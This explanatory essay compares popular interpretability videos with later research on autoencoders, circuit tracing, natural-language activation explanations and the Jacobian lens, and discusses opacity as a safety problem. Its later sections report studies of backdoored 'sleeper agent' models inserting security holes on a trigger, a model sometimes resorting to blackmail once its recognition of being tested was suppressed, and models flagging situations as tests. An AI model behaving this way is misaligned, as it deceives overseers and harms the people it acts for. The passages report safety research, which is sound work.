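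On several forums, the features now steered Gemma about as well as LoRA, which had scored around 0.6 on this model in AxBench. Prompting still did better overall, but the features scored nearly as high for including the concept, so most of the remaining gap came from answers that were less fluent or didn't follow the instruction.

Raising a feature for China led Gemma to answer a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. Raising one for alcohol led it to translate "good evening" into French correctly and then add a warning to drink responsibly. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and don't recommend it for commercial products.

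The scores are also imprecise. When researchers raised a bird feature in Gemma, the model wrote that Walt Disney "started life as a rather plain, mousey-looking bird". The judge gave this zero points on whether it included ornithology.

The study shows only that the best-matched features can steer well, which may not be true of typical features. Jørgensen and Hansen also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well, and Ronge and colleagues used the same model. Some of the fragility may therefore come from that model or its autoencoders.

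### Will larger dictionaries find the dark matter?

Engels, Riggs and Tegmark called an autoencoder's error "dark matter". They used a linear formula to predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its length.

A missing feature produces this kind of predictable error. Suppose an activation is (3, 2) and the dictionary contains only the direction (1, 0). The reconstruction is (3, 0) and the error is (0, 2). For any activation, setting the first number to zero and keeping the second gives the exact error. A larger dictionary could include the direction (0, 1), which would remove the error.

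Other errors come from how the encoder handles features that appear together. In the earlier example with three directions 120 degrees apart, the autoencoder reconstructed A and B perfectly when each appeared alone, but not when they appeared together. A linear formula that predicts zero error for both A and B must also predict zero error for any mixture of them, so it can't predict this error.

A larger dictionary might reduce the second kind of error by adding an entry for the mixture, but that entry wouldn't be a newly discovered concept. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark found evidence of this difference in real errors. The unpredictable part seemed to contain fewer undiscovered features than the predictable part, and autoencoders trained on it did worse. Larger autoencoders also did poorly on mostly the same passages as smaller ones.

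Larger interpretability tools should therefore help explain some of what Olah compares to dark matter in astronomy, but probably not all of it, because some of it comes from the tools themselves.

A dictionary with low error can still be wrong. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a test on artificial data, where the researchers knew every true feature. Three of four leading types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features.

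### Tracing how a model reaches an answer

Circuit tracing is a method for following the steps a model takes from a prompt to an answer, which a list of features doesn't explain. Anthropic published two papers on it in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey and colleagues, applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Willison calls the work a follow-up to Golden Gate Claude.

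The method has five steps:

1. **Build a replacement model.** Researchers train a relative of the sparse autoencoder to imitate the model's perceptrons. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and later ones. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they used 30 million features.
2. **Match it to one prompt.** They run the original model and copy its attention patterns. They then add error terms for everything the features fail to reproduce, so the replacement gives exactly the same output for this prompt.
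3. **Calculate the connections.** With the attention patterns fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. The researchers draw these contributions as arrows that lead from the prompt to the predicted token. They call the result an attribution graph.
4. **Simplify the graph.** They remove the arrows that matter least and group related features.
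5. **Test it.** They change features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

Suppose the input to a "rabbit" feature is 6, with 3 coming from a feature for the sound "-it", 2 from a feature for carrots and 1 from an error term. The graph explains five sixths of the input, but nobody can say what the sixth that comes from the error term represents.

In the best-known result, Claude 3.5 Haiku was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit", were active before the model began the second line, although a model that writes one token at a time could in principle wait until the last word to look for a rhyme. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit",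 which shows that it had been using the rhyme it chose early to write the line.

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, the graphs showed only a small part of what the model was doing. The one-quarter figure is a success rate on prompts chosen by one team, so it doesn't mean researchers understand a quarter of Claude.

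The method also has two built-in weaknesses. It copies the attention patterns without explaining them, and the replacement could reach the right output by a different procedure from the original's. Anthropic has worked on both. The team's publication list, relayed by RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, includes a July 2025 method for explaining attention patterns and an August 2025 study of unfaithful replacements.

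### Turning activations into text

People need training to interpret an attribution graph. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a method that produces ordinary sentences instead. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which starts with three copies of a language model. The first stays unchanged and supplies an activation. The second learns to describe this activation in text, and the third learns to rebuild the activation from that text alone.

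Training rewards the second and third copies for reconstructing the activation closely. Researchers measure this with the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction's squared error to the squared error from always guessing the average activation. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the rebuilt activation was still typically 45% to 63% as far from the original as the average activation was. The text therefore leaves out a lot of the information in the activation.

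This goal doesn't require the text to make sense to people, so two copies of a model could develop a private code. The researchers first trained the copies on summaries written by Claude, which steered them towards readable English. Later, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

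The researchers also returned to the rhyme about the rabbit, using Claude Opus 4.6. The description at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They edited it to be about a mouse, changing "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and converted both versions back into activations. When they added the difference between the two to Claude's activation, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though this worked only about half the time.

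The most useful example is a bug in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The method's descriptions mentioned the other language long before the answer began, as if the user were really a Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found prompts that somebody had translated into English without translating the answers. This is strong evidence for the method because the faulty data existed independently of it.

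However, the descriptions often contain false statements. In the rhyme example, one included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims repeated at several tokens were more likely to be true. Researchers most want to know about a model's hidden reasoning, but claims about it are harder to check than claims about the prompt, which anyone can read.

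For this reason, the team checks important findings with other methods. In one test, a calculator tool gave Claude the wrong answer, 492, and Claude reported the correct one, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out its own answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this by showing that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while Claude processed the question.

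Anthropic's researchers also searched the descriptions for signs that Claude was treating a situation as a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports these signs on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response if even one description mentioned a test, so the figures are useful for comparison but don't measure how often Claude "believes" it is in a test.

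In a harder trial, an AI auditor had to find the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to behave badly. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded only 12% to 15% of the time with natural language autoencoders, and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

The method also takes a lot of compute, because it generates hundreds of tokens to describe each activation. Anthropic says this makes it impractical to run on every token of a long conversation or to use for large-scale monitoring during training.

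### The words a model is ready to say

Two months later, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces the Jacobian lens, a way to read activations that takes less compute. The lens estimates how a small change in an activation would affect the model's scores for every token, both immediately and later in the text.

The effect depends on the prompt, so the researchers average it over 1,000 prompts. If raising one number in an activation by 0.1 raises the score for "spider" by 0.3 in one prompt and by 0.1 in another, the slopes are 3 and 1, and their average is 2. A full table of such slopes is called a Jacobian. Multiplying an activation by the averaged table and then by the model's final matrix gives a ranked list of words the activation tends to make the model output.

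These words often don't appear in the prompt or the answer. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" partway through the calculation. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6. Replacing the "France" pattern with the one for "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, so Claude evidently uses the same pattern to identify the country in all four questions.

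But the lens covers only a small part of the model. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that these patterns represent a few dozen concepts at a time and make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When researchers removed the most active patterns, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

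The lens misses some of the information Claude uses, as one experiment shows. The researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced the "Spanish" pattern with the "French" one. Claude then said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so it must have been using information about the language that the edit hadn't changed.

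In its basic form, the lens can list only concepts that fit in a single token, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable.

The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of how information becomes available to different parts of the brain. Anthropic published commentary on the comparison from outside experts, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory. The paper takes no position on whether Claude has experiences, and its measurements don't depend on the comparison with the brain.

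Anthropic's other work in 2026 includes a study of how representations of emotions affect Claude Sonnet 4.5's output and a tool for examining attention heads. It also continues to study autoencoders. In its May update, Anthropic reported that a feature's connections to later parts of a model help predict whether the feature will steer the model. A June update covered autoencoders that average over a whole turn of conversation.

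### Complete explanations or useful tools?

These mixed results have intensified a disagreement about what the field should aim for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, distinguishes two directions of research. In reverse engineering, researchers start with the parts of a network and try to work out what they do. In concept-based work, they start with something they care about, such as harmful intent, and look for it in the network.

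The most ambitious form of reverse engineering aims for a complete account of a model's computation, perhaps as explicit as a computer program. The main argument for it is that partial tools can miss problems. A probe for harmful intent needs labelled examples, and nobody can label examples of a problem they haven't thought of. The Jacobian lens can't read most of a model's activity, so the absence of worrying words in its output doesn't prove that nothing is wrong.

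Smith and colleagues argue for a more pragmatic approach. They doubt that current autoencoders are close to finding a model's true concepts, and they aren't sure such concepts exist. They also point out that many goals don't require a complete account. A rough approximation might be enough to detect deception or find the cause of a strange failure. Practical tasks also let researchers test whether a method works, whereas nobody has a list of Claude's true features to check a dictionary against.

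Ronge and colleagues suggest prioritising reliable prediction and control of a model's output over interpreting its internal representations. That would suit many uses, but good behaviour in tests can be misleading. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an opportunity to blackmail an executive and never took it. When researchers suppressed internal patterns representing concepts such as "fake" and "fictional", the model sometimes resorted to blackmail. Suppressing them may have affected more than Claude's recognition of the test, but the result is a reason not to rely on output alone.

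The disagreement depends partly on whether large models contain procedures simple enough for people to write down. The network that adds numbers contains one, but how a model recalls memorised facts, such as which sport an athlete plays, may have no short explanation. The failures of sparse autoencoders don't settle this, since a better method might succeed.

So far, partial tools have been more useful in practice. Researchers found the faulty translation data without a complete explanation of how Claude works. But they would need a much more complete explanation to show that a model has no hidden motive, and no current method provides one.

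### Claims in the videos that need updating

The later research strengthens the warning in the title *The Dark Matter of AI*. Autoencoders miss many features and seem to represent some of the others incorrectly, and larger dictionaries may not fix these errors.

According to third-party notes on the video, researchers can "directly control model behavior" with features. This claim needs more qualification. Researchers can use features to change a model's output, sometimes precisely, but the effect depends on the feature, its label, the layer and the strength of the change. Prompting worked better in both AxBench and the study with improved labels. The phrase "human-understandable features" in the notes is also too generous for a whole dictionary, since many labels don't reliably indicate what the features do.

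Sanderson and Sun recommend sparse autoencoders to curious readers, which is still reasonable because circuit tracing grew out of the same idea. But a reader who stops there will miss the methods that Anthropic now uses to investigate new models. The Jacobian lens finds more directions than the model has dimensions, with only a few strongly active at a time. This fits Sanderson and Sun's account of superposition, but it is weak support because the method assigns a direction to every token in the vocabulary by design.

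Researchers can explain some of Claude's individual skills, such as breaking lines and planning a rhyme, but not the whole model, so Welch's title *The most complex model we actually understand* still fits the adding network. Rational Animations describes the field's goal as precisely reverse-engineering a network's algorithms, which researchers have not yet achieved for large language models.

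## Do the videos treat opacity as a safety problem, a puzzle or a solved matter?

The videos treat opacity mostly as a puzzle. Only Rational Animations clearly links it to danger, and does so in two sentences. None of the makers calls the problem solved. The emphasis on the puzzle is a little surprising, because much of the research in the videos comes from teams that study opacity for safety reasons.

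### Why opacity could be dangerous

Training adjusts a model's weights according to its outputs, regardless of how the model arrives at them. Two models could therefore learn different procedures, give the same answers in every test and then behave differently when people use them for something new. Their test results would not reveal the difference, but someone who could read the procedures might see it.

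In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that runs a podcast, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind asks how you can know whether a model is being helpful or just telling you what you want to hear. For example, an honest model and a flattering one would both praise a good business plan. They would differ on a bad plan, but training favours the honest model only if the person grading the answers can see that the plan is bad. As models become more capable than their graders, the graders recognise bad plans less often.

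Dario Amodei argued at length in a 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, that many of the risks of AI arise because we don't understand how models work. Training might produce a model that deceives people or seeks power, and nobody can yet look inside a model to rule that out. *If we don’t understand AI, how can we build it?*, a blog post by the investor SignalFire, repeats the essay's best-known line, that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work".

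Opacity also makes the worry hard to confirm. Nobody can catch a model in the middle of a deceptive plan, so people on both sides argue from indirect evidence. Amodei wants something like an MRI scan for AI models, and he set a goal for Anthropic to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

Google DeepMind gives a milder version in its announcement of Gemma Scope, the collection of autoencoders that Welch Labs features in *The Dark Matter of AI*. The company calls the inner workings of language models "often a mystery, even to the researchers who train them". It hopes that interpretability will help with the everyday fault of made-up answers and protect people from deception or manipulation by autonomous AI agents.

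Another reason to care about opacity doesn't involve deceptive models. The Bau Lab, a university group that teaches interpretability, argues in its course text that people have learned to demand evidence and explanations from authorities. If they accept conclusions they can check only by waiting for the outcome, even from a model that is always right, they return to a kind of superstition in which "the neural network knows best".

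### Would testing be enough?

Nanda describes a culture in machine learning in which it doesn't matter how a network does a task as long as it does it well. Medicine has treated some drugs the same way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and patients were right to take it because it worked.

This objection is strong for common faults. If a model gives bad medical advice once in every hundred answers, testers can find the problem by asking a few thousand questions, without reading any weights.

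Rare faults are harder to find by testing. Suppose a model misbehaves on one prompt in a million. A company that tries 100,000 random prompts has only about a 10% chance of seeing the fault, and would need about 3 million prompts for a 95% chance. If users then send a billion prompts a day, the model will misbehave about a thousand times daily. Testers can improve their odds by searching for faults deliberately, but that works best for the kinds of faults they can think of.

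The comparison with aspirin also fails because a language model, unlike a pill, can pick up on signs that it is being tested. Anthropic's blackmail test with Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that a model's good behaviour can depend partly on those signs. Researchers found this by changing the model's activations, and ordinary testing would have missed it.

A defender of testing can reply that companies should make tests more like real use, for instance by replaying real conversations, and should keep monitoring a model after release. Both would help, but monitoring comes too late if the first failure is a catastrophe, and it doesn't work if nobody can recognise a bad answer. The case for looking inside a model is strongest for these two kinds of failure and much weaker for everyday ones.

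### Can a partial view give false confidence?

A company that can see part of a model may trust the model too much. In July 2026, for example, two podcast hosts discussed the Jacobian lens, Anthropic's method for listing the words a model is ready to output, in a segment of The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM Highlights* titled "Nowhere left to hide". According to the podcast, changes made with the lens have the predicted effect only about 50% to 70% of the time.

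Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, went much further, saying in a 2023 briefing to the US president and a later statement to the UK Parliament that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. The quotation appears in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book about the dangers of superhuman AI. The firm used this false claim to answer advocates of AI safety guidelines in a policy debate. Interpretability researchers at the leading AI companies publicly rejected it.

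A partial tool can mislead even people who use it honestly. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden motive, and a scan flags 80% of those models along with 5% of the harmless ones. A clean result then lowers the chance of a hidden motive from 10% to 2.3%. If the scan catches only 20% of models with hidden motives, a clean result lowers the chance only to 8.6%. A company that believed the scan caught 80% would then underestimate the risk almost fourfold.

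So researchers need to measure how much their tools miss. One way is to plant a fault and see whether the tools find it. Stephen Casper discussed this approach on AXRP (2023), a podcast about research on AI risk. Casper and colleagues had built a benchmark of "Trojan horses", hidden responses that someone trains into a network. For instance, a network might label every image correctly unless the picture contains a particular small patch, called the trigger. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) tested 16 methods that highlight the parts of an image behind a decision. The methods often missed the Trojan horse even on images that contained the trigger.

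Tests like this address the worry about false confidence well because they measure a tool's reliability. Their weakness is that a planted fault may be easier or harder to find than one that arises on its own.

### Could interpretability reveal deception?

Nanda, a founder of mechanistic interpretability, no longer expects the field to give strong guarantees. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead". Nanda sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI models are thinking before competition pushes companies to release models as capable as people. Different teams mapping the features of the same model also got different results, according to *The Story So Far* on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

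There is some evidence on the other side. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour. In a follow-up, Anthropic researchers found that simple linear probes could predict from a model's activations when it was about to misbehave, scoring above 0.99 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5.

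This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew about the behaviour because they had planted it. An AI auditor using natural language autoencoders usually failed to find a model's hidden motive when it didn't have the model's training data.

These results rule out the popular hope that a scan could soon certify a model as honest. They are consistent with the more modest claim that looking inside a model sometimes reveals problems that tests miss. Nanda still works on interpretability for this reason, as one safeguard among several. Opacity by itself is not evidence that a model is dangerous, but it removes one way of finding out whether it is, which matters more as people trust models with more important tasks.

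### What the makers tell viewers

The published Rational Animations script and the 3Blue1Brown transcript give each maker's exact words. For Welch Labs, the table uses Welch's titles and descriptions, and other people's summaries and notes. These can omit a passing remark, so "none reported" doesn't prove that Welch never made one.

| Video | Opacity | Safety reason | Progress | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
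| Rational Animations, June 2024 | "We don't know what it is they worked out" | Existential risk, and use in hiring, healthcare and criminal justice | Circuits for curves, dogs and cars | Neurons with several meanings |
| Welch Labs on AlexNet, July 2024 | "We stopped understanding AI" | None reported | Maps of concepts, and Golden Gate Claude | Many concepts that nobody can easily explain |
| 3Blue1Brown, August 2024 | Interpretation is "exceedingly challenging" | None | "Interesting partial results" | A full account "remains unsolved" |
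| Welch Labs on scaling laws, by September 2024 | "We don't know why" | None reported | Perhaps "an ideal gas law for AI" | Unclear whether the line is fundamental |
| Welch Labs on dark matter, December 2024 | "Dark matter" | None reported | Millions of features, and steering | Features that nobody has extracted |
| Welch Labs on the adding network, December 2025 | Implied by "actually understand" | None reported | A full procedure for addition, and one skill of Claude's | Successes in full-size models are rare |

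#### Rational Animations

Frost's script opens with an ordinary puzzle. In 2018, researchers trained a network to judge heart risk from pictures of people's eyes, and it also learned to tell their sex very accurately. Frost writes that "we're not entirely sure" how. The script then lists important uses of AI, adds that "many experts believe that these models might even one day pose existential risks", and concludes that it will really matter that people understand how the models make choices.

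Viewers learn from this that opacity matters for safety, but not why. Frost doesn't say whether the experts fear deception, misuse or something else, and never explains that a model could behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. The tone soon becomes more hopeful. Frost points out that scientists learned a lot about the human body by studying cells and about materials by studying atoms, and suggests "zooming in" on networks in the same way.

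Near the end, Frost comes closer to the actual argument, writing that researchers can sometimes read what a model "thinks is true" from its activations, and that this is often more accurate than the answer the model gives. Frost concludes that a model's answers don't always reflect what it knows, and leaves viewers to decide what to make of that.

The description fits a method that Burns and colleagues introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). The method looks for a direction in a model's activations that assigns opposite truth values to a statement and its negation, since only one of them can be true. On average, it was about 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

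But the method can also pick out things other than truth that come in opposites. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere added one of two random words to the end of each prompt, and the method often identified the added word instead of the truth. By the time of the video, there was good reason to doubt that the method reads what a model "knows", which makes Frost's most unsettling hint one of the least secure claims in the script.

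#### 3Blue1Brown

None of the 347 segments in the transcript of Sanderson and Sun's lesson mentions danger, AI safety or AI alignment. The word "align" is used only in the geometric sense, for vectors that align with directions. Sanderson mentions reinforcement learning with human feedback, a method for making a model behave as people want, but only as a subject for a later chapter.

Sanderson says within the first minute of the lesson that a full account of how models store facts "remains unsolved", and less than a minute later calls interpretation "exceedingly challenging". The worked example comes after both statements. In the last five minutes, Sanderson returns to opacity and presents it as a mathematical surprise. Superposition might help explain both why models are hard to interpret and why they improve so much with size.

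A curious viewer can still find the safety argument. Sanderson promises links to Anthropic's posts on sparse autoencoders, and Anthropic's researchers discuss deception and other dangers in their work on Claude. But Sanderson doesn't say in the lesson that these dangers are why Anthropic does the research.

#### Welch Labs

Third-party notes on the Welch Labs video about AlexNet describe Hinton's team as trading explainability for performance. The complaint is about lost understanding, and neither the notes nor a machine-made summary of the video connects it to any harm. Massa Medi's embellished retelling of the video ends by calling the deeper organisation of these models "elusive and, frankly, awe-inspiring".

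*The Dark Matter of AI*, a Welch Labs video, had the best opportunity to raise safety, because the research it covers comes largely from safety teams. The notes on the video mention alignment only in connection with instruction tuning. The note-taker labelled three of the eight notes "AISafety", including the one on steering, but none of the three gives a reason to fear an opaque model. They describe Gemma Scope's size but don't mention the hope of guarding against deception.

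The December 2025 Welch Labs video on the adding network ends with an image that sounds like a warning. According to notes on the video, Welch quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's comparison of training a language model to summoning ghosts, and presents AI as alien rather than human-like. The notes are a rough guide, since they put the study of Claude's line breaks at 12:27, while the chapter list in the video's description puts it at 30:02. The "Final thoughts" chapter lasts 98 seconds, and the description links to Karpathy's essay without mentioning safety.

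On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Karpathy said, "We're not actually building animals," but he wasn't making a point about danger. He thinks language models are a different kind of intelligence because they start by imitating text that people have written, whereas evolution shaped animals.

The ghost image could lead into the argument about safety. If a model is a different kind of intelligence, its friendly answers are weaker evidence of friendly motives than a person's would be. But the notes don't report that Welch made this argument, and viewers are left to decide whether the ghost is frightening or just strange.

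In the description of the scaling-law video, Welch similarly treats the missing explanation for the laws as a scientific problem rather than a hazard, comparing them to the physics of gases.

### What viewers lose without the safety motive

What counts as success depends on why someone is studying opacity. Nanda and colleagues replaced most of the adding network's neurons with formulas, and its answers barely changed. Someone solving a puzzle would call that a success, but someone checking a powerful model for hidden behaviour would want to know about the neurons left unexplained. Similarly, a sparse autoencoder's errors are a nuisance to a scientist looking for features, while a safety researcher would worry that they might contain hidden behaviour.

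Viewers who haven't heard the safety argument also can't judge public claims that depend on it. After seeing Golden Gate Claude and a map of concepts, they might think Andreessen Horowitz's statement that researchers have "resolved" the black-box problem is about right. They would need to know what people want interpretability for to see how far that statement is from true.

A video maker could still reasonably leave safety out. Sanderson can show on screen that a dot product is 2, but can't show that a future model will deceive people. Treating the safety argument fairly would mean including objections and replies, which would take up a good part of a 22-minute lesson. A brief mention like Frost's leaves viewers to trust "many experts" with no way to check what they say. It could also put off viewers who think worries about AI are exaggerated but would have enjoyed the mathematics.

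Curiosity also motivates the researchers themselves. On AXRP (2023), Nanda argued that many confusions about networks, including those about alignment, will be easier to resolve once researchers really understand something inside them. Nanda added, "I also think it's kind of scientifically fascinating." A lesson that conveys only the fascination is incomplete, but it doesn't misrepresent why researchers do this work.

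In *When it Comes to AI*, Newport also argues for explaining mechanisms, praising the writer James Somers for looking inside the black box before drawing conclusions about what AI does. Newport notes that the calculations inside are nothing like the motivated inner voice that people associate with thinking.

Explaining the mechanism removes a bad reason to fear a model, the idea that it has an inner voice, but doesn't answer the stronger safety argument, which never depended on one. The models in *Sleeper Agents* inserted security holes by multiplying matrices.

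3Blue1Brown's omission of safety therefore seems fine, because the lesson is about how a perceptron works and Sanderson is honest about what nobody knows. Leaving safety out of *The Dark Matter of AI* would be harder to defend, because its subject is a tool that companies built partly for safety. One sentence would have been enough, such as one saying that researchers want to know whether a model that behaves well in tests has learned to be honest or only to pass the tests.

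### Can a clear example make a whole model seem understood?

A viewer who follows the Michael Jordan neuron example step by step may feel that they know how ChatGPT stores facts. Psychologists have studied this kind of feeling for decades, but not with these videos.

In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood things like zippers, cylinder locks and flush toilets. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of some of these devices and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell because trying to explain a device showed them how little they knew about it. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. They first found it in 16 Yale graduate students, then in larger groups.

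The drop was much smaller for facts, such as the names of capital cities, and there was none for procedures like baking cookies. People were especially overconfident about devices with a large share of visible parts. Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people mistake what they can see for an explanation in their heads. Animation might encourage this mistake because it makes hidden parts visible.

Video can have a similar effect on confidence in practical skills. *Easier Seen Than Done* (Kardas and O'Brien, 2018) reports six experiments with 2,225 people in total. In one, people watched a video of someone pulling a tablecloth out from under a set of dishes. Those who watched it 20 times were more confident that they could do it themselves than those who watched it once. In another, repeated viewing made people expect to throw darts better, but it didn't improve their throws. People who had watched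 a juggling video became less confident once they held the pins themselves.

A smooth presentation can also raise confidence without adding knowledge. In *Appearances can be deceiving* (2013), Carpenter and colleagues showed students one of two short videos with the same script, about why calico cats are nearly always female. The same speaker was fluent and looked at the camera in one video, but hunched over notes and hesitated in the other. Students who saw the fluent version predicted they would remember nearly twice as much as the other students predicted, but the two groups remembered about the same amount.

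These experiments all concern people's confidence in their own knowledge or ability. The videos could also lead viewers to overestimate what experts know. A viewer could understand the Michael Jordan neuron perfectly and still wrongly believe that researchers have found it in GPT-3.

In *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* (2016), Sloman and Rabb told people about invented natural phenomena, such as a new kind of glowing rock. Some read that scientists had fully explained the phenomenon, and others read that they had not. Nobody received the explanation, but those told that scientists had one rated their own understanding higher. The effect disappeared when people read that the scientists were keeping their explanation secret.

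This suggests that a statement like "remains unsolved" should lower viewers' confidence in their own understanding, as well as protect the maker from criticism. Sanderson makes the statement before the example begins, which is probably better than adding it at the end. Welch puts the uncertainty in the titles of several videos, where people who don't watch will also see it. But the evidence for either benefit is indirect, since Sloman and Rabb used a few sentences of text rather than a persuasive 20-minute animation.

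A plain caveat may not be the best remedy, either. In *Saying the wrong thing* (2008), Derek Muller (later known for the science channel Veritasium) and colleagues randomly assigned 364 first-year physics students to different videos about Newton's laws. Students learned more from versions that raised common misconceptions and corrected them than from a plain explanation. By the same reasoning, Sanderson might do better to state the mistake and correct it, for example by saying, "You may now think researchers have found this neuron, but they haven't."

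Karpathy offers a stricter test of understanding, also on the Dwarkesh Podcast: "If I can't build it, I don't understand it." This test would expose much of the illusion that Rozenblit and Keil describe, because a viewer who tries to program the adding network's procedure will soon find out which steps they missed. But it wouldn't settle whether anyone understands a language model, because engineers routinely build language models without being able to explain what the models have learned.

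Everyday language can easily blur the difference between seeing inside a model and understanding it. A writer for IBM who had never written code set out to understand AI after reading Amodei's remark that its creators don't. After a few weeks, the writer was surprised that "we actually can see inside" a large language model. A reader could easily take this as contradicting Amodei, but both statements are correct, because researchers can see the model's numbers and explain only some of what they mean.

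### What viewers' reactions can show

No published study seems to have tested what people learn from any of these videos, or whether the videos change their views about the risks of AI. The closest available evidence is the viewers' comments, but it is weak. A copy of the Welch Labs page for the AlexNet video shows 20 viewers' comments and a count of 342,468 views. People who comment are unlikely to be typical viewers, and the website may have favoured popular comments.

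Most of the 20 comments praise the video. One viewer writes that the pictures made concepts "click" after years of struggling with them, which could be real learning, the illusion of it or some of each. Another jokes that AI seems to have started working at the moment people stopped understanding it. The only critic is the viewer who disputed the title. Nobody mentions danger. These reactions fit a video that presents opacity as a puzzle, but 20 comments can't show that the presentation caused them.

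A simple experiment could test this. Researchers could randomly assign people to watch the 3Blue1Brown lesson as it is, without its statements about what remains unsolved, or with an added minute on why safety researchers care. Before and after the video, they could ask viewers to rate how well they understand language models and how well they think experts do. They could then ask viewers to explain how a model recalls a fact from training and to say whether anyone has found the Michael Jordan neuron in a real model.

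## Who advises, pays for and corrects these videos?

Researchers at two of the companies whose work the videos explain have helped the video makers. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind talked with Sanderson before the 2024 lesson on stored facts, and with Welch before the 2025 video on the network that does addition. Welch Labs also thanks Emmanuel Ameisen and Wes Gurnee of Anthropic, in the 2025 video's description, for discussing their study of how Claude breaks lines of text.

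### What the researchers' help improved

Welch drew on existing code as well as conversation. The video's code builds on two notebooks, which are documents that mix explanations with runnable programs. One is Nanda's. The other contains solutions to an exercise from ARENA, a course that trains people for technical work on AI safety, although the video itself has no reported mention of safety.

With only the published paper, Welch could have done little more than redraw its figures. The notebooks made it practical to train a fresh copy of the network and look inside it. Welch then disagreed with Nanda about where the network multiplies, and said so in the same description that thanks Nanda. This is good evidence that the help didn't make Welch a spokesperson for the researchers.

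Sanderson's conversation gave the Michael Jordan example a basis in research, but Sanderson and Sun leave out the results from Nanda's team that went against it. The reason isn't clear from the video's one-sentence credit. The results may never have come up, or Sanderson may have thought they would complicate the lesson too much.

A conversation before production is also a much weaker check than a review of the finished video. Nothing indicates that Nanda checked the final lesson, and the impossible packing demonstration, in a different part of it, was published. Welch talked with two of the line-breaking study's authors but still titled a chapter "Anthropic finds 6D manifolds", although the curve it refers to is one-dimensional.

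### What it may narrow

All three researchers Welch thanks were explaining their own work. The description doesn't thank anyone from the teams that found other ways for a network to add, or from the team that disputes the clock explanation, though Welch may have consulted critics without thanking them. Welch also gives viewers a link to a Quanta Magazine article in which one of those other researchers, Ziming Liu, describes networks that the team couldn't decipher.

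The description links people who want to learn more about interpretability to Nanda's own guide for beginners. But Nanda is also critical of the field. By July 2025, Nanda thought it had overrated sparse autoencoders, and Nanda's account of the adding network is more modest than Welch's title. An insider can therefore contribute criticism, if the video's maker passes it on, but may be less likely to bring up results that compete with their own.

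The choice of examples also depends on what companies release, such as Gemma and its public collection of features. Failures are harder to animate. Google DeepMind's team wrote at length about failing to reverse-engineer how a model looks up an athlete's sport, but a 20-minute video has to show something that works by the end. So video makers would probably favour successful results even if no company contacted them.

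The two channels are also not independent checks on each other. Sanderson hosted a guest video by Welch about image generators, *But how do AI images and videos actually work?* (transcript dated 2026), and Welch recommends Sanderson's lessons on language models in the description of his AlexNet video. If both channels present an idea the same way, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

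### Where the money comes from

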